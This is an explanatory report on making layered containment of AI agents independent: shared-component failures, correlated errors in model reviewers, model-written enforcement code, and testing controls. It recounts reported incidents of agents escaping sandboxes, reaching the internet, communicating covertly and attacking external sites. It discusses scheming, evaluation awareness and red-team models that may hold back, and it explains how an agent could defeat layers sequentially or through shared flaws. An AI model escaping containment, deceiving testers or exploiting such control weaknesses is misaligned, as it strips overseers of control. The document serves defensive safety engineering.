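Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. Each "yes" earns points, and the total gives a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for the computers that make decisions, or between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that even designers find many questions hard to answer, that the standard doesn't explain its scores, and that improving one or two answers may leave β unchanged.

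An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows a wider range, from about 0.1 percent with the best rating on every factor to 30 percent with the worst. For two layers that each fail 1 percent of the time, these extremes give joint failure rates of 0.011 and 0.305 percent. Humphreys gave operating procedures the most weight, more than physical separation. AI developers could easily overlook procedures if they think of independence only as a property of machines.

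Software makes the estimate harder. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues adapted the model for digital control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022), partly because engineers have so little data on shared software failures. They also needed to let one component belong to several groups, each with its own shared cause. The payroll monitor, for example, might share a login service with the firewall and an AI model with the release gate.

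The basic model also assumes that the layers are of the same kind. For different layers, engineers can substitute the geometric mean of their failure rates, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. Suppose a monitor fails 10 percent of the time and a firewall 0.01 percent. The geometric mean is about 0.32 percent, so a β of 10 percent gives a shared part of 0.032 percent. That is impossible, because the two layers can't fail together more often than the firewall fails. For layers this different, the company should directly estimate how often the monitor fails when the firewall has failed.

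A single value of β for an AI developer's controls would therefore be mostly guesswork. The model is still useful for showing which changes are worth making and for checking whether a safety claim holds if β is 20 percent instead of 2 percent.

### An agent that looks for the shared flaw

The beta-factor model suits equipment such as valves and alarms, whose failures aren't deliberate. A capable agent, however, can try different ways of causing a failure until it finds one that also disables the system meant to catch it.

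In the example with a β of 10 percent, an attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a shared flaw. If an agent makes 1,000 different attempts, each with that chance, it has a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one. It can then reuse that flaw, and so can any other agent it tells. From then on, nearly every attempt gets past both layers, and a β estimated from earlier failures no longer applies.

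Even layers that share nothing can give less protection than you would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1 percent chance of success. An agent that has to get past two layers in the same attempt will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can get past the first layer and stay past it while it works on the second, it will need about 200. Reliability engineers call this a cascading failure. The definition of common-cause failure that Rausand and Lundteigen consider the most comprehensive excludes cascading failures.

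OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. But an agent can get past them one at a time unless someone detects or reverses the first breach before the agent gets past the next control. The company can make detection or reversal more likely by starting each attempt in a fresh sandbox and treating a breach of one layer as an emergency even if the others held. OpenAI also expects models to attack the controls themselves, and recommends further controls to prevent, detect and limit such attacks.

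A safety case can use β for accidents, such as a configuration error or a crashed server. If the agent may be searching for weaknesses, the reviewer should assume that each shared component has already failed and ask which layers still work.

### Finding the components that layers share

The map of what the model can change starts from the agent and works outwards. To find shared components, the company starts from the layers and works backwards:

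1. For each layer, list everything it needs in order to work, including machines, software, settings, credentials and people.
2. For each item on the list, add whatever that item needs, and continue down to the power supply or cloud provider.
3. Put the components in the rows of a table and the layers in the columns, and mark which layers need which component.
4. For every row with more than one mark, write down what the marked layers do if the component stops working, and what they do if someone hostile controls it.
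5. Separate the layers at that component, or count them as one layer against its failure.

Part of the payroll company's table might look like this:

| Component | Sandbox network rule | Cluster firewall | Monitor | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff login service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository that holds the settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kernel of the host machine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
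| AI model that reviews the agent's work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI model that wrote the layer's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The login service needs attention first. If it stops working, staff can't change anything, which is inconvenient but safe. But an attacker who controls it can log in as an administrator and change all four layers, so the four layers count as only one against that attack. Step 4 covers both cases because engineers who plan only for breakdowns may conclude that a service like this is harmless.

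Rausand and Lundteigen list shared factors to look for, including design, hardware, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures and location. It is easy to leave people out of a table like this. If one engineer sets up both firewalls and misunderstands how the address list works, both firewalls will have the same mistake, even if they come from different manufacturers.

A root cause makes one item fail, while a coupling factor exposes several items to the same cause. If four layers accept the same administrator login, a weak password is a root cause and the shared login is a coupling factor. A stronger password makes every layer safer but leaves them coupled. Separate administrator accounts for the firewall would protect it even if someone stole the password for the other layers.

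The calculation can include each known shared component separately, with a small β for any that nobody found. Suppose two layers share a login service that has a 0.05 percent chance of compromise during a release, each layer fails 1 percent of the time, and the company sets the remaining β at 2 percent. The chance that both layers fail is then about 0.08 percent. Giving the layers separate login services would reduce it to about 0.03 percent. In July 2026, a table of shared components would have included the package service that connected OpenAI's supposedly separate runs.

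### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Two layers that share no machines or staff can still fail together if their designers made the same mistake. Software engineers once hoped to avoid this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, the majority should almost always be right.

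In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

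Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places.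 When they asked the programmers which parts had been difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

In the published counts, one program failed on average about 700 times in the million tests, and a pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore greatly reduced failures, but there were still far more than the 0.4 or so expected if the programs had failed independently.

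Some pairs were also much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those tests. A system that went wrong only when both failed would have been no safer than version 8 alone. A buyer could not have predicted this from who wrote the two versions or where they were written.

Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications and doesn't show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately, and that the experiment tested only whether versions fail independently.

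Testing can't easily show whether the layers of a particular system are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95 percent confident that two layers fail together less than once in a million attempts, a company would need about three million attempts without a joint failure. If the limit were once in a billion, it would need about three billion.

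Cost once limited N-version programming, since *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. The lower cost makes it more important to know whether models make the same mistakes as one another, as people do.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

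*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Rate from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
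| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often, though only by a few percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who picks a reviewer from another company therefore can't be sure the models are different.

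Kim and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong, and the judge would also get half of those wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the tasks they both get wrong, the judge approves wrong answers on 3 percent of all tasks. If they matched only at the chance rate of one in three, it would approve wrong answers on 1.7 percent.

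Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases.

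The payroll company could use this formula to compare two AI reviewers. Suppose it gives them 200 patches with known faults. The first misses 40 and the second misses 50. If they were independent, both would miss the fault in about 10 of the same patches, but both miss it in 30. They are both right on 140 patches and both wrong on 30, so *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.85. The expected value is 0.65, which makes *k* about 0.57. Adding the second reviewer reduces the share of missed faults from 20 to 15 percent, rather than to the 5 percent expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

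Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

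Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so a company reusing its own training methods can't explain the result. They did not establish the cause.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and measured similarity with multiple-choice questions. Reviewing a patch is a different task, since a reviewer may notice a bug that it would have written itself. The studies also measured mistakes, so they don't show whether one model would let another's deliberate sabotage through. Still, their results are a good reason to test for independence rather than assume it.

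More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

For a safety control, this suggests letting any reviewer block a change instead of taking a vote. A veto lets a single reviewer that catches a problem stop the change, but it also means more sound changes are blocked by false alarms. If 15 reviewers each independently object to 2 percent of sound changes, about 26 percent of sound changes will be blocked. Two or three reviewers chosen for their differences would be more practical.

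### When models write the enforcement code

Models now write much of the software at AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much of that code is in sandboxes, graders or monitors. But at that rate, a developer should assume that some of its controls contain code written by the model they restrain, or by a closely related model, unless its records show otherwise.

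An enforcement layer can be outside a model's control and still not be fully independent of it, if the model wrote it. The payroll agent may be unable to change the network filter today, even though the same model wrote the filter last month. Any flaw the model introduced, by mistake or on purpose, would still be there.

The more ordinary problem is that layers can share a mistake. Suppose the company asks a model to write a check that holds any payment above $10,000 until a manager approves it. The model's code looks at each payment separately, so it misses batches of small payments to one account that add up to much more. The model also writes the tests, which cover only single payments, so the check passes them all. Another copy of the model reviews the work and finds nothing wrong. The code, the tests and the review all have the same gap, and adding reviewers that work from the same incomplete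 instructions may not close it. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors based on the same documents as the software they watch have this problem too. They recommend that operators review such monitors and add measurements from an independent source.

Deliberate flaws are harder to rule out. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler altered to add a hidden entrance whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognised its own source code and added both alterations to any new compiler it produced. Someone could then delete the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler would still add the hidden entrance, even though a reviewer who read all the source would find nothing.

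Krentsel and colleagues adapt the lesson to coding agents. They argue that engineers should treat software that agents write as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise, whether or not they suspect malice. In a safety case, the concern extends to tools that the model helps to maintain, such as the compiler, the build system or the program that prepares its successor's training. A flaw in any of these could affect software that the model never touched.

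Human review doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers have limited time. If models write 80 percent of the code and people write as much as they did before, there is five times as much code to review. Reviewers who used to spend an hour on each change would have 12 minutes. They could reserve the full hour for changes to the controls, as long as those are a small part of the total.

The enforcement layer can be separate in authorship even if people didn't write every line of it. The company needs evidence that the layer works, and that evidence shouldn't depend on the model the layer restrains or on a reviewer likely to make the same mistakes as that model. The company can get this evidence in several ways, which protect against different problems.

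### Keeping the trusted base small

The less code the safety claim depends on, the more carefully people can check that code. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read 2,000 lines in ten hours, but two million lines would take 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping the "trusted region" (the code, credentials and resources whose compromise would be catastrophic) as small as possible and isolated from code that agents write.

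A small program can make only simple decisions, such as blocking every connection except those to ten listed addresses. It can't judge whether a request to one of the ten is suspicious. The company could therefore put the address filter in the trusted base and leave the complicated monitor outside it. The monitor would still catch problems, but the claim that the agent can't reach the internet wouldn't depend on it.

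The filter's 2,000 lines of code also depend on an operating system, a compiler and a machine. If the filter shares a server with the agent's sandbox, the trusted base includes that server's kernel and grows to millions of lines. A separate machine with very little other software costs more but keeps the trusted base small.

When the trusted base is this small, the simplest way to avoid shared authorship is to have people write it. Two engineers could write and review a 2,000-line filter in a few weeks, and models could continue to write the payroll software. This seems worth the engineers' time for the core of an enforcement layer, but it won't work for a large monitoring system that changes every day.

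### Protecting the files that define the controls

The company also has to prevent an agent from changing the trusted base during routine work. It can list the protected files and have the repository reject any change to them that the security team hasn't approved, following the same approval procedures as for releases. An agent could still propose a fix to the filter, but the change would go to a small group of people who expect to read it closely.

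The list of protected files has to include itself, since an agent that can edit the list can remove a file's protection. It also has to include everything the protected files use, such as a shared library that supplies the network filter's address-matching function. Copying that function into a protected folder avoids the need to protect the whole library, but someone then has to copy later security fixes by hand.

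This remedy takes little effort and works immediately, but it doesn't help with code that a model wrote before the protection began. The company would have to use the repository's record of who made each change to find that code, then review or replace it. If agents have been using engineers' accounts, the record won't show which changes came from a model.

### Building the program twice

A reproducible build lets the company check that the program a machine runs was compiled from the source code that reviewers read. The engineers first remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date. Two machines with different administrators then compile the same source. If the resulting programs have different fingerprints, something has gone wrong on at least one machine.

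This catches a build machine that secretly adds code, provided the other machine doesn't add the same code. It doesn't catch Thompson's compiler, because both machines would use it and produce identical programs with the same hidden entrance. Here a second compiler from an unrelated source can help:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile that same source code again.
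3. Compare the output with what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

If neither compiler has been tampered with and builds are reproducible, the two outputs should be identical, because the programs that produced them follow the same source code. A hidden alteration in the suspect compiler would make the outputs differ, unless the second compiler contained the same alteration. This method, called diverse double-compiling, again relies on two tools not sharing a flaw, but a compiler from before coding agents existed is unlikely to contain anything that a recent model added.

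None of these comparisons can find a flaw in the source code, because the faulty payment check would compile to the same faulty program every time.

### Proving that the code meets its specification

Tests cover only the cases that someone tried, so a program can pass them and still break a written requirement in an untested case. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. A formal proof covers every case that the specification allows, and they say that a sound one can close the gap. They cite seL4, IronFleet and work at Amazon Web Services as examples of such proofs in real systems.

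Formal proof has an unusual advantage when a model writes the code, because the model can write the proof too. A small program called the proof kernel checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it. The company then has to trust the proof kernel and the statement that the model proved, rather than thousands of lines of code.

People have to read that statement carefully. "No single payment above $10,000 leaves without approval" is true of the faulty payment check, so a proof would succeed and batches would still get through. Krentsel and colleagues think people can sometimes rule out such omissions when the task has strict limits. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so the specification can state the correct output for every pair. A rule that allows ten network addresses can be specified almost as completely,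 although someone still has to establish that all traffic passes through the filter. A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour is much harder to prove correct, because nobody can fully specify what "suspicious" means.

Formal proof therefore works best for the small, simple code that people could also write and check themselves. For a filter that protects the internet from a frontier model, it may be worth having people write and check the code and also verifying it with a formal proof.

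### Choosing a different model as reviewer

The company will probably rely on AI to review much of what lies outside the trusted base. A reviewer from a different developer is a sensible default, but evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that switching developers removes only part of the overlap in the models' errors. They recommend measuring each model-judge pair's error rate against known correct answers.

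The payroll company can try candidate reviewers on the faulty patches it already uses to test its grader, and on faults that the generating model wrote and failed to notice. It should choose the reviewer that catches the most of those faults, even if another model scores higher on general benchmarks. The company has to repeat the comparison when it replaces either model, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

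Giving reviewers different evidence also helps. One reviewer might read the patch and its tests, while another sees only the company's pay rules and the payments the repaired program produced. The second reviewer might notice that 40 small payments went to one account even if it would have written the same faulty check, just as a payroll clerk who has never read the code might.

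## Testing whether the controls hold

The access table, the list of shared components and the approval rules describe how the payroll company's controls should behave, but a setting may be wrong, or an alert may go to someone who has left the company. The company therefore has to test the controls, and repeat each test when something the test depends on changes.

| Test | Question | When to run it |
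|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Does the agent's real access match the access table? | Before every run |
| Layer test | With one layer off, do the others still work? | After a change to a layer or to anything the layers share |
| Red-teaming | Can a capable attacker get through when it tries? | Continuously, and before a stronger model arrives |
| Incident replay | Would the monitor and the staff catch an incident that has already happened? | After a change to the monitor or the response procedure |

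### Checking the configuration

The payroll company's access table has 40 cells, and 29 of them are marked "no". Before each run, a script inside the sandbox can use the agent's credential to attempt all 29 forbidden actions. It should also attempt the permitted actions, because a script that has lost its network connection would fail at all 29 and make the isolation look perfect.

This check comes first because it is quick and catches an ordinary fault. On 29 July 2026, Irregular, the supplier in Anthropic's incidents, notified OpenAI of a similar case. OpenAI reports that the evaluation's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, and a model attacked a real website. The model did not need a sophisticated escape. Trying to open an outside address once before the evaluation would probably have exposed the fault.

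A script tests only the routes its author thought of. OpenAI also has models search its systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). It advises other organisations to begin with read-only scans. Such scans suit the payroll company too, since a scanning agent with write access would have to be added to the map of what models can change.

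### Switching off one layer at a time

The company needs to know how often the monitor misses actions that get past the sandbox. It can't measure this while the sandbox stops everything, so it has to let some actions through on purpose. It can do this safely in a copy of the environment that has invented salaries, worthless credentials, and one of the company's own servers in place of the internet.

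| Layer switched off | Test action | What should still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox network rule | Connect to the stand-in server | The cluster firewall blocks the connection and the monitor raises an alert |
| Cluster firewall | Connect to the stand-in server | The sandbox rule blocks the connection and the monitor raises an alert |
| Monitor | Connect to the stand-in server | Both network controls block the connection, and the monitor's silence sets off an alarm |
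| Release gate | Submit a program that nobody approved | The deployment broker refuses to install it |

After the September case, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, either of which should be enough to prevent the same access, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). If a connection attempt fails with both blocks on, the tester learns only that at least one of them works. Testing OpenAI's claim requires switching off each block in turn and trying the connection again.

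The company should also test the layers with their shared components switched off. If the login service stops, for example, the deployment broker should block all installations instead of skipping its checks. Automatic stops need testing too, and triggering one on a harmless run every month would test the mechanism that failed in September.

### What counts as a breach

Before each test, the company should write down what observable event outside the agent would count as a breach. For the connection test, this could be a request arriving at the stand-in server. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because the agent can claim a breach that didn't happen or fail to mention one that did.

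In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) specified what evidence would show that each unsafe operation had happened, then looked for it in the coding agents' tool calls, execution records and changes to files. When requests supplied risky code, the agents refused 44 percent of them, so a tester who counted refusals would have expected at most 56 percent to succeed. The verified rate of unsafe operations reached 74 percent. When requests were in plain language, the agents refused 28 percent and the verified rate reached 54 percent, so assuming that every request they didn't refuse had succeeded would have overstated the danger.

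Ge and colleagues also distinguish a refusal from an attempt that fails, which matters when the company is testing a control outside the agent. Suppose a tester tells the payroll agent 300 times to connect to the salary database. The agent refuses 200 times. It tries the other 100 times, and the firewall blocks every attempt. There is no breach, but only 100 of the 300 trials test the firewall, and the other 200 are evidence about the agent.

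### What 300 clean runs establish

If every run has the same independent chance *p* of a breach, the chance of 300 runs without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and lower when *p* is higher. After 300 clean runs, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 1 percent. For any large number of clean runs, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

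| Clean runs | Upper bound on the chance of a breach per run | Breaches this still allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But if the company expects a million runs a year, 300 runs without a breach don't rule out 10,000 breaches a year.

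Ordinary work lowers the bound slowly because most runs contain no attempt to get out, so a red team makes attempts deliberately. Suppose it makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The company concludes, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of such attempts would succeed. If separate tests show, with the same confidence, that the agent makes such an attempt in fewer than one ordinary run in 1,000, the company can expect fewer than 10 breaches in a million runs. Its confidence in that figure is at least 90 percent, since each of the two limits has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The calculation assumes that the agent's attempts in ordinary work are no better than the red team's.

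After a breach, the company will repair the flaw and start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. It should still report the series that ended in a breach, because a later series can be clean by chance. If the true breach rate is 1 percent per run and the repairs make no difference, a company that starts ten series of 300 runs has about a 40 percent chance of completing at least one without a breach.

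### When the bound does not apply

The calculation assumes that the tested runs resemble the ones the safety claim covers. That assumption fails if the deployed model is stronger than the tested one. Earlier models stopped trying when they reached the sandbox's limits, so their clean record could not be used to bound the failure rate of the long-running model OpenAI described in July 2026. That model took an hour to find a way out in one evaluation, so a 30-minute test would have missed the problem.

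A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method reduced how often its o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, from 13 to 0.4 percent, but warns that models getting better at recognising evaluations may have confounded the results. If the payroll agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, only about 30 of the 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves at work. The bound then rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent, and there is no bound at all if the agent recognises every test.

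Repeated tasks weaken the result too. If the 300 runs are 60 tasks repeated five times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the company has only about 60 independent results and a bound of about 5 percent. Missed breaches also raise the bound. If the company's instruments detect only half of all breaches, the bound for 300 clean runs doubles to 2 percent.

### OpenAI's red-teaming of its rebuilt environment

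During the 11-day pause after the September case, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to break out of its research environment. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber. Exame reports that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents source code and hints. This made it a more demanding test of the environment, since an agent in training would have to find this information itself, but the hints may also have steered the agents towards weaknesses that staff already suspected.

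The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, communicated across boundaries and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in the company's own services. There were also weaknesses in virtual machines and in the separation that shared hardware provides. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

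OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told the affected suppliers. It contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added systems to detect covert communication between agents. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February. Nobody knew then that the flaw was a security problem. No new version came out until OpenAI reported it, so a company that promptly installed every release would still have been running the flawed version.

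OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would notice. Containment therefore still depends on the monitors detecting an escape and on staff acting in time. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security, according to TechCentral.ie. Red-teaming is a good way to check this claim because testers can compare their own list of attempts with the alerts. OpenAI also accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses.

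The token count measures effort. If a serious attempt took ten million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cover 30,000 attempts. Even if all 30,000 failed, that would still be consistent with a success rate of 100 in a million. OpenAI's testing did find flaws, so a reviewer should ask how quickly new discoveries became less frequent. If the last tenth of the tokens uncovered as many new flaws as the first tenth, the search probably ended too early.

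### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. NDTV Profit reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to interrupt them.

In September, staff stopped a run about two and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, they would have stopped the July agents more than a day before the breach. But staff also have to understand what an alert means. When OpenAI locked down the package service in early July, it didn't yet understand the full scale of what was happening, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A replay through the monitoring system can't show whether people would have responded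 better to the new alert.

The test is also easier because OpenAI knew what had happened in July when it expanded the monitoring, so the system may do worse on an incident that nobody expected. The agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid the new monitor. The 30 minutes mean little without a count of false alarms, since a monitor that raised an alert every half hour would pass the same test. The company should replay an ordinary week through the system and count the alerts.

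Another kind of replay puts the model back in a reconstructed environment and lets it take new actions. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases before restoring access to its long-running model. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The agent can react to the safeguards in this test, but it may not misbehave again, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. If a model repeats the misbehaviour one time in five, the company needs 14 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

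The payroll company can reduce the effect of hindsight by withholding some incidents from the people who build the monitor. With 12 recorded incidents, it could give them eight and test the monitor on the other four. It can also replay a recorded incident for the on-call staff without warning and time their response. The two 30-minute limits that Help Net Security describes, one for issuing an alert and one for clearing it or pausing the run, can serve as pass marks. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, so a drill should time that step separately.

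### The METR and Redwood Research assessment

METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort at OpenAI, on company devices that never left the premises.

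OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In some earlier reviews, the evaluators could independently disclose what a company had removed. Here they couldn't, although they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

The researchers also estimated that 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic for models at GPT-5.5's level or above was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If serious misbehaviour is spread evenly across all traffic, a monitor that examines all the eligible traffic and catches 90 percent of the misbehaviour in it would catch 68 to 85 percent of the total. It would catch less if agents misbehave more often in unmonitored traffic. A safety case should therefore report coverage alongside the detection rate.

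OpenAI told the evaluators that it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Their findings therefore can't show how well the system OpenAI described in October performs.

The evaluators recommended checking agents every few minutes or messages instead of only at the end of a task, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI*. They also advised OpenAI to confirm that monitoring is taking place, reassess it periodically and isolate it better from the agents. Confirming that the monitor is running is the easiest of these steps, and the hourly test alert would partly accomplish it.

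In March, METR published the results of a comparable exercise at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. For a safety case, knowing whether flaws undermine written claims is more useful than knowing how many flaws there are. The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to test later versions of its monitoring.

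### When a developer's own models test its walls

OpenAI's own models attacked its environment, and OpenAI itself decided that the protections were good enough to resume training, so a sceptic could reasonably question the value of such a test.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces a model trained for red-teaming, argues for using models on the grounds that current approaches are a bottleneck because they don't scale. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. A practical reason to use the developer's own models is that the attacker in the test should be at least as capable as the model in the sandbox, and the developer may be the only organisation that has such a model.

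The objection matters little for flaws that a model finds, because an engineer can reproduce them. It matters much more when the model finds nothing, since a tester related to the model in the sandbox may overlook the same weaknesses or deliberately hold back. To check for this, the company can plant 20 known flaws in its copy of the environment and count how many the red team reports. Missing most of them would show that the tester is weak or unwilling. Finding most of them is less conclusive, because a model could report the flaws that look planted and withhold others.

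The company can also compare two red teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. This assumes the teams search independently. Two teams using the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. One team should therefore use another developer's model or human specialists.

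In an earlier collaboration with OpenAI, outside testing by AISI led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI used AISI's attacks on its monitoring systems to make those systems more robust. A small outside team can't search as much as OpenAI's agents did during the pause, but it can choose targets that the developer overlooked and judge whether the results support the safety claim. A developer of frontier models therefore needs both agents and outside testers.

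### Repeating the tests after a change

A company that changes its systems every day can't run a full red-teaming campaign after each change. The table of shared components helps it choose which tests to repeat. The sandbox rule and the monitor both depend on the host machine's kernel, so if the payroll company updates the kernel, both layers need new tests before the next run. Correcting a label in the payroll program affects neither layer, so they don't need to be retested.

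Red-teaming has to continue even when the company changes nothing, because attackers improve and people discover new flaws in old software. OpenAI says teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

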